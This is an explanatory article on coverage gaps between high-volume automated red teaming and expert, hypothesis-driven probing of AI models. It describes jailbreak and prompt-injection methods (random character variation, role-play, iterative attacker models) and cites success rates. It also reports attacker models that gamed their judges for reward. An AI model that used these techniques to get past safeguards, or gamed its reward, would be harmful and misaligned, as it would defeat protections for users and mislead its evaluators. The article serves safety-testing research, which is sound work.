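# Coverage gaps between brute-force and reasoning-driven red teaming of AI models

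## What are the two ways of red teaming, and what is a coverage gap?

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it to find its failures before other people exploit them or are harmed by them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. In computer security, the term still means a staged break-in to a network, but in AI it has a narrower meaning. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, attended that year's DEF CON hacker convention and reported that most people there took "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model and examining its output.

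Testers can red team a model in two ways. In brute-force red teaming, they generate a very large number of attacks, with little or no idea why any of them should work, and keep the ones that do. In reasoning-driven red teaming, they form a hypothesis about where and why the model is weak, test it, and revise it. A language model accepts any text, so neither method comes close to trying every possible input. Both miss failures, and anyone with a limited testing budget needs to know whether they miss the same ones.

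### What an exercise consists of

Suppose a shop wants to know whether customers can talk its chatbot into promising refunds the shop does not owe. The target is the chatbot together with any filters around it, and the goal is to get such a promise. The attacker, a person or a program, writes the messages, and the query budget caps how many the attacker may send. The judge, also a person or a program, decides whether a reply such as "we'll see what we can do about your money" counts as a promise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out much the same parts formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and insist that the judge is only a stand-in for the success criterion the testers care about.

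When the target is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, the testers must also define the attack surface, which is the interfaces or content that the attacker can reach. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. The agent can seem to comply without doing anything, or do something that its reply doesn't mention.

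The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly affect the success rate. If a forbidden request gets through once in a hundred tries, an attacker who tries 392 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%, of succeeding at least once. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. One jailbreak method had scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 sampled replies per request in which to succeed and the second had one.

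"Attack success rate" can also mislead, since it can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals that at least one attempt reached. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced a little over 62,000 successes, roughly one in thirty. The rate by goal was 100%, because attackers got every model to produce every targeted behaviour at least once.

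Automated judges also give different results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them over the same 1,040 replies and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and on which of two Llama models had replied. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of harm. In one example, a model asked for fake news offers an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases scores this as a successful attack, but a human reader may see no plausible harm in it. Some of the variation is error, as when one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. These problems affect any count of failures, which also omits failures the judge doesn't recognise.

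### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and safety classifiers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot trained not to write insults might refuse a direct request for one but write it when asked for a scene with a foul-tempered pirate. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an attacker model that OpenAI trained, lists rewording, role-play and indirection among the usual jailbreak methods. A universal jailbreak is a pattern that works, with small changes, across many forbidden requests.

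Prompt injection can reach an agent through what it reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a café's reviews, and one reviewer has included a line telling any AI to finish with a poem about soup. The assistant ends its summary with the poem, although the user wrote nothing hostile. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and call it direct when the user types the overriding instruction into the chat.

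A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. In the pirate case, it might block the insult after the chatbot has written it, so the attacker has to get past two models. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such classifiers, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks them to find their weak points.

### From hand-written attacks to attacker models

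Until 2022, people did most red teaming by hand. Developers paid annotators to provoke a chatbot and write down what happened. This was effective, but the expense limited the number and variety of failures they found. Microsoft had prepared its Twitter bot Tay for many kinds of abuse before releasing it in 2016, but missed the kind that users then used to coax racist posts out of it. The company withdrew Tay within 16 hours of its release. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic scaled up the manual approach in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which came with 38,961 recorded attacks.

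In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published in February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model to write the test questions. The attacker model was the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive language, was the judge. In the simplest version, they prompted the attacker model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensively. This procedure uses no theory of where the chatbot is weak. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing and did not promise that it would find every oversight.

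By 2024 OpenAI was combining the two. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the prompts, from automated red teaming, in which models or templates generate them, and from mixed methods that use both. For the image generator DALL·E 3, people exploring freely found gaps, including images that could lend themselves to misinformation. GPT-4 then expanded their prompts into a much larger test set, and a GPT-4 classifier checked how the system handled it. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) categorizes red teaming in nearly the same way. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that did not work.

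### Brute force and reasoning as ends of a range

The distinction between manual and automated red teaming often overlaps with the one between reasoning and brute force, but the two are different. It helps to consider separately who attacks, how many attempts they make, and whether a hypothesis guides the next attempt.

Red teaming methods range from brute force to reasoning-driven, depending on the hypothesis behind the attack. At the brute-force end, the attacker just repeats the request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly forbidden requests, unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. Repetition alone came close to that, though the comparison is rough because the two studies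 used different judges and some of the requests were hardly forbidden.

Some methods fall between the two and learn from results without explaining them. In one variant, Perez and colleagues gave the attacker model questions that had already drawn offensive replies, as examples to imitate. Many later systems use the judge's verdict on one attack to shape the next, and they store the attacks that worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out the drawback that when a stored attack stops working, the tester cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack is just a poor fit for the new case.

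Their own system is at the reasoning end, and models fill every role in it. One model writes a hypothesis about a coding agent with three parts: a mechanism, the condition that enables it, and the observation that would refute it. The mechanism might be, for example, that edits which are harmless one at a time can together remove a security check. Another model writes the attack only after the hypothesis is written, so that nobody can invent an explanation afterwards to fit the result. A further model compares the agent's behaviour with the hypothesis and marks it confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. The system keeps an explanation only if it has at least three confirmations, including one in which the attack caused its intended harm, and (c + 1)/(n + 2) is at least 0.6, where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. An explanation with three confirmations therefore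 passes with one refutation (0.67) but fails with two (0.57).

So a machine can test hypotheses, at least in the procedural sense, without making a huge number of attempts. Mao and colleagues' system made between 28 and 100 attempts for each combination of agent, model and scenario, while the DeepMind attacker made half a million. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes the field of automated red teaming as moving towards models that diagnose a failed attack before proposing another.

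An experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of guidance. They gave one attacker model, with no further training, the same number of queries under two arrangements. In one, it made independent attempts. In the other, it made them in sequence and could see how the target had responded to each. The sequential attempts were more successful, and their lead tended to widen as the query budget grew. Since the attacker and the number of queries were the same, the difference must come from what the attacker could learn from earlier responses. This doesn't show that the attacker formed hypotheses, since it may only have adjusted its wording in a promising direction.

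A crowd of people, on the other hand, can behave like brute force. Almost 2,000 participants made the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 agent contest, about 900 each. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports an earlier contest in which participants sent 560,161 exploratory prompts, 7.7% of which succeeded. They wrote most of the prompts by hand, though some teams built tools to test at scale. Individual entrants surely had theories, and the winning teams described their methods. But no shared hypothesis guided the overall effort, and people who work separately can end up attacking the same weakness. Purpura and colleagues, citing Ganguli's team, note that crowdsourced attacks can turn into templates that add little coverage.

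A team's size and its skill are also separate, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies manual exercises by each. Ahmad and colleagues want every area of testing to begin with motivating questions or hypotheses about what the risk is, who it affects, and who poses it. Running more tests cannot supply that starting point. CSET made the same observation about the software frameworks used at DEF CON, which automated the tedious work of repeating each prompt but could not be used to determine which failures were worth looking for.

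### What a coverage gap is

Comparing two approaches requires a unit, and single successful prompts make a bad one. A chatbot that goes along with any question resting on a dubious premise has one weakness, however many such questions an attacker writes. The set of related inputs on which a target fails for a common reason is a failure region. With regions as the unit, two approaches A and B divide the target's failures into four groups:

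| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds it** | found by both | found by A only |
| **A misses it** | found by B only | found by neither |

The coverage gap of approach A is the bottom row, which holds everything in a stated space of failures that A did not reach. Suppose A finds 30 regions and B finds 12, including 8 that A also found. Although A finds far more, running B as well adds 4 regions, for a total of 34. Those 4 are the part of A's gap that B can reveal. Neither approach finds the regions in the bottom right cell, so their number has to be estimated.

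The words "stated space" matter because an attack can trigger a failure that the judge does not detect, and that failure still ends up in the bottom right cell. Perez and colleagues note, for example, that a judge trained on hate speech will not detect misinformation.

An attack method can therefore produce more successes without finding more kinds of failure, as the 2022 work shows. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. After training with the weakest of the penalties they used to keep its questions varied, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained version. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it kept repeating one approach that worked, asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

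Newer methods show the same split. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that the Mousetrap attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while TreeAttack, one of the high-diversity methods, succeeded 11.0% of the time. Even a good diversity score only measures how varied the attacks are, and varied attacks may all expose the same failure region. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report a success rate but only 11 evaluate the diversity of the attacks.

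Perez and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the failures that people and machines find. They listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply from their chatbot, and found that 37 of them were missing from an earlier dataset of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. The human questions were also more often offensive in themselves (36%, against at most 19% of the generated ones), which led the team to conclude that people and machines were concentrating on different failures. But a noun phrase is a crude proxy for a failure region, and the count doesn't include failures that people found and the machine missed.

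## What does high-volume automated attack miss?

High-volume automated attack misses failures that its generator, the program or model that writes the attacks, rarely or never triggers, and failures that its judge scores as safe replies. More attempts can help find the rare failures, but not those that the generator cannot trigger or that the judge scores as safe.

### The odds of hitting a failure region

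If a single attempt has probability q of landing in a particular failure region and making the target fail, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N, as with the 392 tries at a forbidden request. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for repeated attempts at a maths problem or a jailbreak, and it fits data on both.

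If q, the chance that a single attempt finds the region, is one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts will find it 95% of the time. If q is 10^−8, a million attempts will find it only about 1% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 300 million attempts, and if q is zero, no number of attempts will find it.

A hypothesis about where a model is weak changes q by changing which messages are generated. For example, the shop's chatbot, which must not promise refunds, might have weak safeguards in Welsh. A program that scrambles letters in English complaints will never write a Welsh one, so its q for this region is effectively zero. A tester who suspects the weakness writes every message in Welsh. If one in twenty of those messages draws a promise, 60 of them have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. However, they will miss any failure that occurs only in English.

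The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption by accident in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks sent the same prompt every time, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. Their hundred attempts were in effect a single attempt. They raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

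### Random variation of a single request

The simplest search resubmits one forbidden request with random changes until the model complies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled letters, changed capitals and added character noise while keeping the request readable. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 variations of each. At least one variation worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and for 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent Sonnet each request once, unchanged, it complied with 0.6% of them.

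Best-of-N gets models to comply with many harmful requests, but it changes only the surface of each request and keeps the same wording, language and framing. It therefore can't find failures that depend on a persuasive story, a series of messages or a document that an agent reads. Its successes also do little to explain why a model fails. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted text prompts that had worked, they worked again only about 30% of the time. The team found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and concluded that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns.

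What a search varies can matter more than how often it tries. Zhang and colleagues attacked three small open models protected by SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. They allowed 100 queries for each of 100 harmful behaviours. Character noise broke 3% of the behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B and none on the other two models. When they rewrote each request in an entirely different format and repeated it 100 times, they broke 67%, 22% and 15%. (Under a stricter standard, which required operationally useful detail, the new format broke 24, 8 and 1 of the 100 behaviours.)

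Volume still mattered, since a single attempt in the new format succeeded less than 5% of the time on Llama. But repetition helped only if the generator could reach the weakness, and each generator reached failures that the other mostly missed. Against a different defence, a safety classifier, the new format made little difference, while varying the characters raised the number of broken behaviours from 13 to 57.

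### What the power law predicts

Hughes and colleagues found that, for most models, success grows with volume along a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^−b

ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and a and b are constants for a given model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000, which implies that b is about 0.28. At that rate, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR), and 100,000 attempts would break about 88% of the requests. To test such forecasts, the team fitted the law to 1,000 text attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

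For any single request, −log(ASR) should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than the observed power law. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slower decline to averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Easy requests succeed early, leaving a tail of requests with tiny success probabilities. For the power law to have exponent b, the share of requests whose single-attempt success rate is below p must shrink like p^b as p approaches zero. With b at 0.28, lowering p tenfold only about halves that share. Every request to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the attempt budget, so it had no such tail and did not follow the power law.

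The exponent therefore depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. They warn that their fitted constants are specific to one attacker, target, judge and dataset. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than a rival attack at one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

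Even for a fixed list of prompts, the power-law exponent may not be constant. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts against small open models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted to the first 100 variations misjudged the share of prompts still unbroken after more attempts by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. Biroli's curve, which lets the exponent change, stayed within a factor of about 1.2. A fixed power law will tend to underestimate the attack when the exponent rises, and Hughes and colleagues' earlier forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often. Biroli mostly added noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt, but a check with character noise showed the same pattern.

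These curves cover only failures on the listed requests. They also can't distinguish a very hard request from an impossible one. Under the stricter judging that Biroli tried, attacks never succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 prompts. All 10,000 attempts on a prompt would fail about 90% of the time if q were 10^−5, and every time if q were zero. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, but 10,000 attempts can't confirm this. Their formula approaches 100% as N grows because of the shape of the curve they chose.

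### Suffixes found by gradient

Gradient-guided suffix search calculates which changes to try instead of making them at random. The attacker keeps the request fixed and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The attacker then uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps in that string would most raise the probability of a chosen reply, usually an opening that agrees to help, makes a promising swap, and repeats.

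Automated suffix search can turn up inputs that nobody would think of trying. But Beutel, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024) that the attacks often look unlike anything a person would write, and that the search tends to find a narrow set of suffixes. It therefore misses failures that users could trigger with ordinary language. The search also needs the model's weights, so testers can attack a closed model only with suffixes found on an open one, some of which also work on the closed model.

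### Attacker models that adapt to refusals

An attacker model can change the context of a request as well as its spelling. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model receives the target's last refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines of attack at once: the attacker model writes variants of each prompt, a scorer rates the target's replies, and the program drops the weakest branches. In both methods, the goal, the scorer and the range of ideas the attacker model can draw on stay fixed.

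Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used both methods on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. He also tried one-shot persuasion, which reframes the request once without feedback, and static obfuscation, which applies fixed templates such as encodings and stock role-plays. Uncensored open models wrote the adaptive attacks. A scorer flagged apparent successes, and Franco counted one as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. An earlier version used three judges, but one of them confirmed nearly everything. He later added Fable 5.1, using a newer attacker model and only two of the four attacks.

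| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR), part of the list only | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The rows use different units. Each tree search counts as one attempt, so its rate is a share of requests, while the rate for static obfuscation is a share of attempts, with six per request. The gap remains after correcting for this, because even if all 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, they would cover 1.0% of the list, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

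Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, but his experiment supports a narrower claim. Its 46,956 static attempts on each model consisted of six templates, each tried once per request. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a weakness, six attempts would miss it more than 99% of the time. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random variations of the same request on older models, but Franco did not run that test on frontier models.

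The adaptive attacks also have blind spots. TAP ran only three levels deep, and about half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first level. Franco takes this to mean that further searching brings diminishing returns, but it could also mean that the attacker model had used up its few good framings. Pruning discards any approach that looks poor at first but needs several steps to work. PAIR stops at its first success, so it finds at most one successful attack per request.

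The choice of method also affects how safe a model looks. Testing Fable 5 with persuasion alone would have found 33 jailbreaks, while tree search found 393. Fable 5 had a lower jailbreak rate than Opus 4.8 under tree search largely because it returned no text to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. Among the prompts it did answer, tree search succeeded on 9.7%, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

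A more restricted kind of adaptive search chooses among known jailbreaks and cannot discover new ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes algorithms that shift attempts towards whichever jailbreaks have been working. When only the ten weakest jailbreaks were left in the set, these algorithms reached a success rate of about 50% across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing without feedback.

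### Why reinforcement learning collapses onto a few tactics

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself, which usually narrows the range of its attacks, as with Perez and colleagues' "invisible" questions. The hundredth success with a tactic earns as much reward as the first, and training makes rewarded attacks more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible attacks add up to one, the others become less likely.

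Suppose an untrained attacker model puts one prompt in a thousand in region A and the same share in region B. In 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly hit both. If training then moves 90% of its prompts to A and leaves one in a million for B, 10,000 attempts will find B only about 1% of the time. Training has made the attacker's success rate far higher and also widened its coverage gap.

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this. They had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded each attack that both worked and differed from the earlier ones. The reward for difference was one minus the highest similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence. In one version, they removed the part of the comparison that reflected the goal, so the attacker had to change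 its style to earn this reward. The target was GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean less similar attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals and tests | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
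| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, new style rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding diversity therefore recovered much of the variety with a moderate drop in success rate. But the success rates in the table come from a general moderation filter. When the team checked whether attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts 3%. The attackers had mostly produced whatever set off the filter, regardless of their goals. The diversity scores could also be misleading. Attacks trained with the curiosity reward scored much higher than those from plain reinforcement learning, but the team read them and found them fairly uniform.

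A more recent attempt improved attacks much more for familiar kinds of goal than for new ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pursue any attack goal described in words. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, such as eliciting insults. On new kinds, such as getting a model to write code that imports non-existent software packages, it rose from 21% to 29%, and another version reached 38%. The successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

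The team then rewarded the attacker for producing attacks that differed from the untrained model's. In one set-up, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on new goals, but slightly less often on familiar ones. In the set-up that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. The team lacked the computing budget to test whether better tuning would have fixed this. When they read the attacks from training with this reward, they could not identify any additional features.

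### Grids and seed prompts

Quality-diversity search builds variety into the search procedure instead of rewarding it. In Rainbow Teaming, the best-known example, the tester defines a grid with axes such as risk category and attack style. The program mutates existing prompts, and a new prompt replaces the one in its cell only if it works better. Because each cell keeps its own best attack, a single tactic cannot displace all the others.

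The tester still has to choose the grid's axes, and Beutel and colleagues note that the method therefore takes more curation. If a failure depends on something the grid leaves out, such as the length of the conversation, it gets no cell of its own. The program may find it by chance and then overwrite it with a stronger, unrelated attack.

Automated attacks can also be limited by their starting prompts, or seeds. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that Rainbow Teaming and most jailbreak methods produce prompts close in meaning to their seeds. When they plotted prompts by meaning, the attacks from several such methods overlapped heavily with the seeds. Their own system uses no seeds and has an attacker model write from the viewpoints of many invented personas. Its hardest prompts succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 75% and 10% for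 the strongest seed-based method they tested.

Those rates are weak evidence of new failure regions, because Diao and colleagues kept only prompts that a trained scorer had rated likely to succeed. Personas also limit coverage, since the generator can produce only prompts that its attacker model would write for one of them.

### Failures the judge does not recognise

If each of N independent attempts produces a given failure with probability q, and the judge recognises it with probability r, the search records the failure at least once with probability 1 − (1 − qr)^N. If either q or r is zero, the search never records it.

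Padmakumar and colleagues saw this happen with garak, an open-source testing tool whose detectors mostly search replies for fixed patterns. Its malware detector looked only for code, and it marked some successful attacks as failures because its patterns did not cover the programming language the target had used. For another goal, the detector looked for an image link that leaked data, but the attacker's instructions did not fully specify an image, and the recorded success rate was zero. Conversely, an attacker trained directly on the malware detector learned to ask for a vague "script for security purposes", which earned the full reward even if the script was harmless.

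Adding judges does not recover missed successes if they review only what the first judge flagged. Franco acknowledges that his panel could remove the initial scorer's false alarms but not find the successes it had missed, so his rates are lower bounds. In a small sample that he read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that checks only the opening would mark many of these as safe, and a suffix search that targets an agreeable opening does not steer towards them.

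Biroli gives a rare indication of how much judges can miss. One of his judges flagged 4.4% of the replies and the other 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 replies from one model, only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Of the replies that both judges had passed, 3% were also harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Both judges passed about 95% of all replies, so if the sample was representative, they missed harmful replies amounting to nearly 3% of the total and caught harmful replies amounting to less than 1%.

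A judge that fails to recognise a type of failure does more damage when its scores also guide the search. In tree search, a branch that led to an unrecognised failure gets a low score, so the program prunes it. In reinforcement learning, the attacker gets no reward for that failure and drifts towards ones that are rewarded, as Beutel and colleagues' attackers drifted from their assigned goals towards the moderation filter. The low r then also lowers q, making later attempts even less likely to reach the region.

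## What does expert probing miss?

Expert probing tends to miss failures outside the testers' experience or the task they are paid to do. It also leaves most combinations of topic, language, framing and conversation length untried, because every attempt takes a person's time. Its advantage over high-volume attacks is that experts can change what they look for as they learn about the target.

### How an expert works

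Suppose a shop's chatbot refuses refunds all morning, then promises a tester one near the end of a long chat about a birthday present. The tester suspects either that the shop's instructions have less effect as a conversation grows or that the chatbot is misapplying a rule about gifts. Another long chat about a present would not distinguish between these causes, since both predict another promise. So the tester holds twenty short conversations about presents and twenty long ones about a kettle that the customer bought for himself. If the chatbot promises refunds in nine of the long conversations and none of the short ones, length is the likelier cause.

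The tester then checks whether the explanation generalises. If a long conversation weakens the instruction about refunds, it should weaken others too, so the tester tries discounts and delivery dates. If the chatbot also invents discounts late in a conversation, the tester has found a failure region that covers many of the shop's rules. If it doesn't, the explanation was too broad, and the tester looks for something particular to refunds. A program that only rewords single messages would never find these failures, because they appear only in long conversations.

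In practice, expert probing is often unsystematic. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. It identifies 12 strategies and 35 techniques. One interviewee described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and compared the techniques to a pile of unlabelled powders and potions. Most kept no structured record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. Without one, a tester can't tell afterwards which explanations the evidence ruled out or which areas nobody tried. The interviewees were working when the technology was new, so formal teams today may well be more systematic.

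### What people reach that volume does not

An expert can question the threat model, meaning the account of who might be harmed, by whom and how. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues looked at a website that wrote illustrated children's stories on request and realised that users could insert their own instructions. He explained this to an acquaintance, who soon had the site showing gruesome pictures. A list of forbidden chatbot requests would probably not include this failure, because much of the harm came from the pictures appearing on a site for children's stories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt to a particular system as red teaming's key advantage over fixed tests, but says that red teams can still miss important classes of risk.

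Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on who receives it. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who spends twenty turns goading a chatbot into being rude is unlikely to be shocked when it is. But if the chatbot reveals private information after twenty turns, the risk is real no matter how hard the user had to push.

Domain knowledge helps testers recognise failures as well as cause them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes Anthropic's 2022 exercise, in which some crowdworkers asked for instructions that only someone with knowledge of weapons or chemistry could assess. The researchers didn't know whether those workers had that knowledge. *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), therefore had medical professionals judge medical conversations and members of a targeted group judge attacks on that group. Group members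 found that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. They more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. The difference for the rule on stereotypes (44% against 41%) could easily be chance.

But group members were not significantly better than outsiders at attacking the chatbot. In the earlier formula, their background seems to have raised r, the chance of recognising a failure, more than q, the chance of causing one.

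People can also pursue a failure through a long conversation, if the task allows it. Conversations in the STAR study averaged 16 turns. Most conversations in Anthropic's 2022 exercise lasted between one and four turns, so they could not have exposed a weakness that appears late in a conversation, like the chatbot's refund promise.

### Where testers cluster

Anthropic's 2022 exercise shows how uneven manual coverage can be. Ganguli and colleagues gave 324 crowdworkers an open-ended instruction to make an AI assistant behave badly, then mapped all the recorded attacks, placing similar conversations close together. The clusters included large ones around offensive and discriminatory language and small ones around animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Reviewers who labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks most often chose discrimination, hate speech, violence, lying or cheating, and bullying. The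 clusters are not failure regions, because the map groups conversations by content and the same trick applied to two topics might appear in two places.

The researchers saw no attacks in the crowd's data that asked for harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but had kept them loose to encourage creativity. The data also lacked the role-play attacks that Anthropic's own staff found informally, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character.

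Pay and uneven participation explain some of the clustering. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however original their attacks were. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing the group and the term's first letter each time. About 50 people wrote around 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects the habits of a small share of the workers.

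Experts, like crowdworkers, borrow from each other. One of Inie's interviewees described the community as at most a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted and adapted each other's ideas. People can also arrive at similar strategies without copying. In the user study behind *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), novices came up with their own strategies that resembled existing jailbreaks, such as disguising the purpose of a request.

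Testers' backgrounds narrow the search further. Of the 115 crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's survey, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to be interviewed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that most company-employed red teamers have limited expertise in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are especially scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and that the standard automated test sets are in English, so expert and automated testing can both miss failures in these languages.

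Time also limits how much experts can cover. A team that wants to test 10 topics, 10 framings, 10 languages and 5 conversation lengths has 5,000 combinations to try. Anthropic's crowdworkers could finish at least ten conversations an hour. At ten an hour, one attempt at each combination would take 500 hours, and 60 attempts at each, as in the Welsh example, would take 30,000 hours.

People also stop long before a program would. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI study, 127 remote workers attacked two versions of a small model, the original and one with extra safety training. They averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and succeeded on 36% of tasks, compared with 52 attempts and 12% on the retrained version. A few dozen attempts will usually miss a rare weakness unless the tester already suspects it and tests for it.

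### Assigning testers to combinations

STAR was an attempt to even out coverage by telling testers where to look. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule that the tester should get the chatbot to break;
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high);
- the use to imitate, such as searching for information;
- a topic, which the tester chose freely but had to settle before starting;
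- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target, by race, gender or both.

The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations, about 37 each. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read the explanations and gave another rating. The testers were paid for their time, which removed the incentive to rush.

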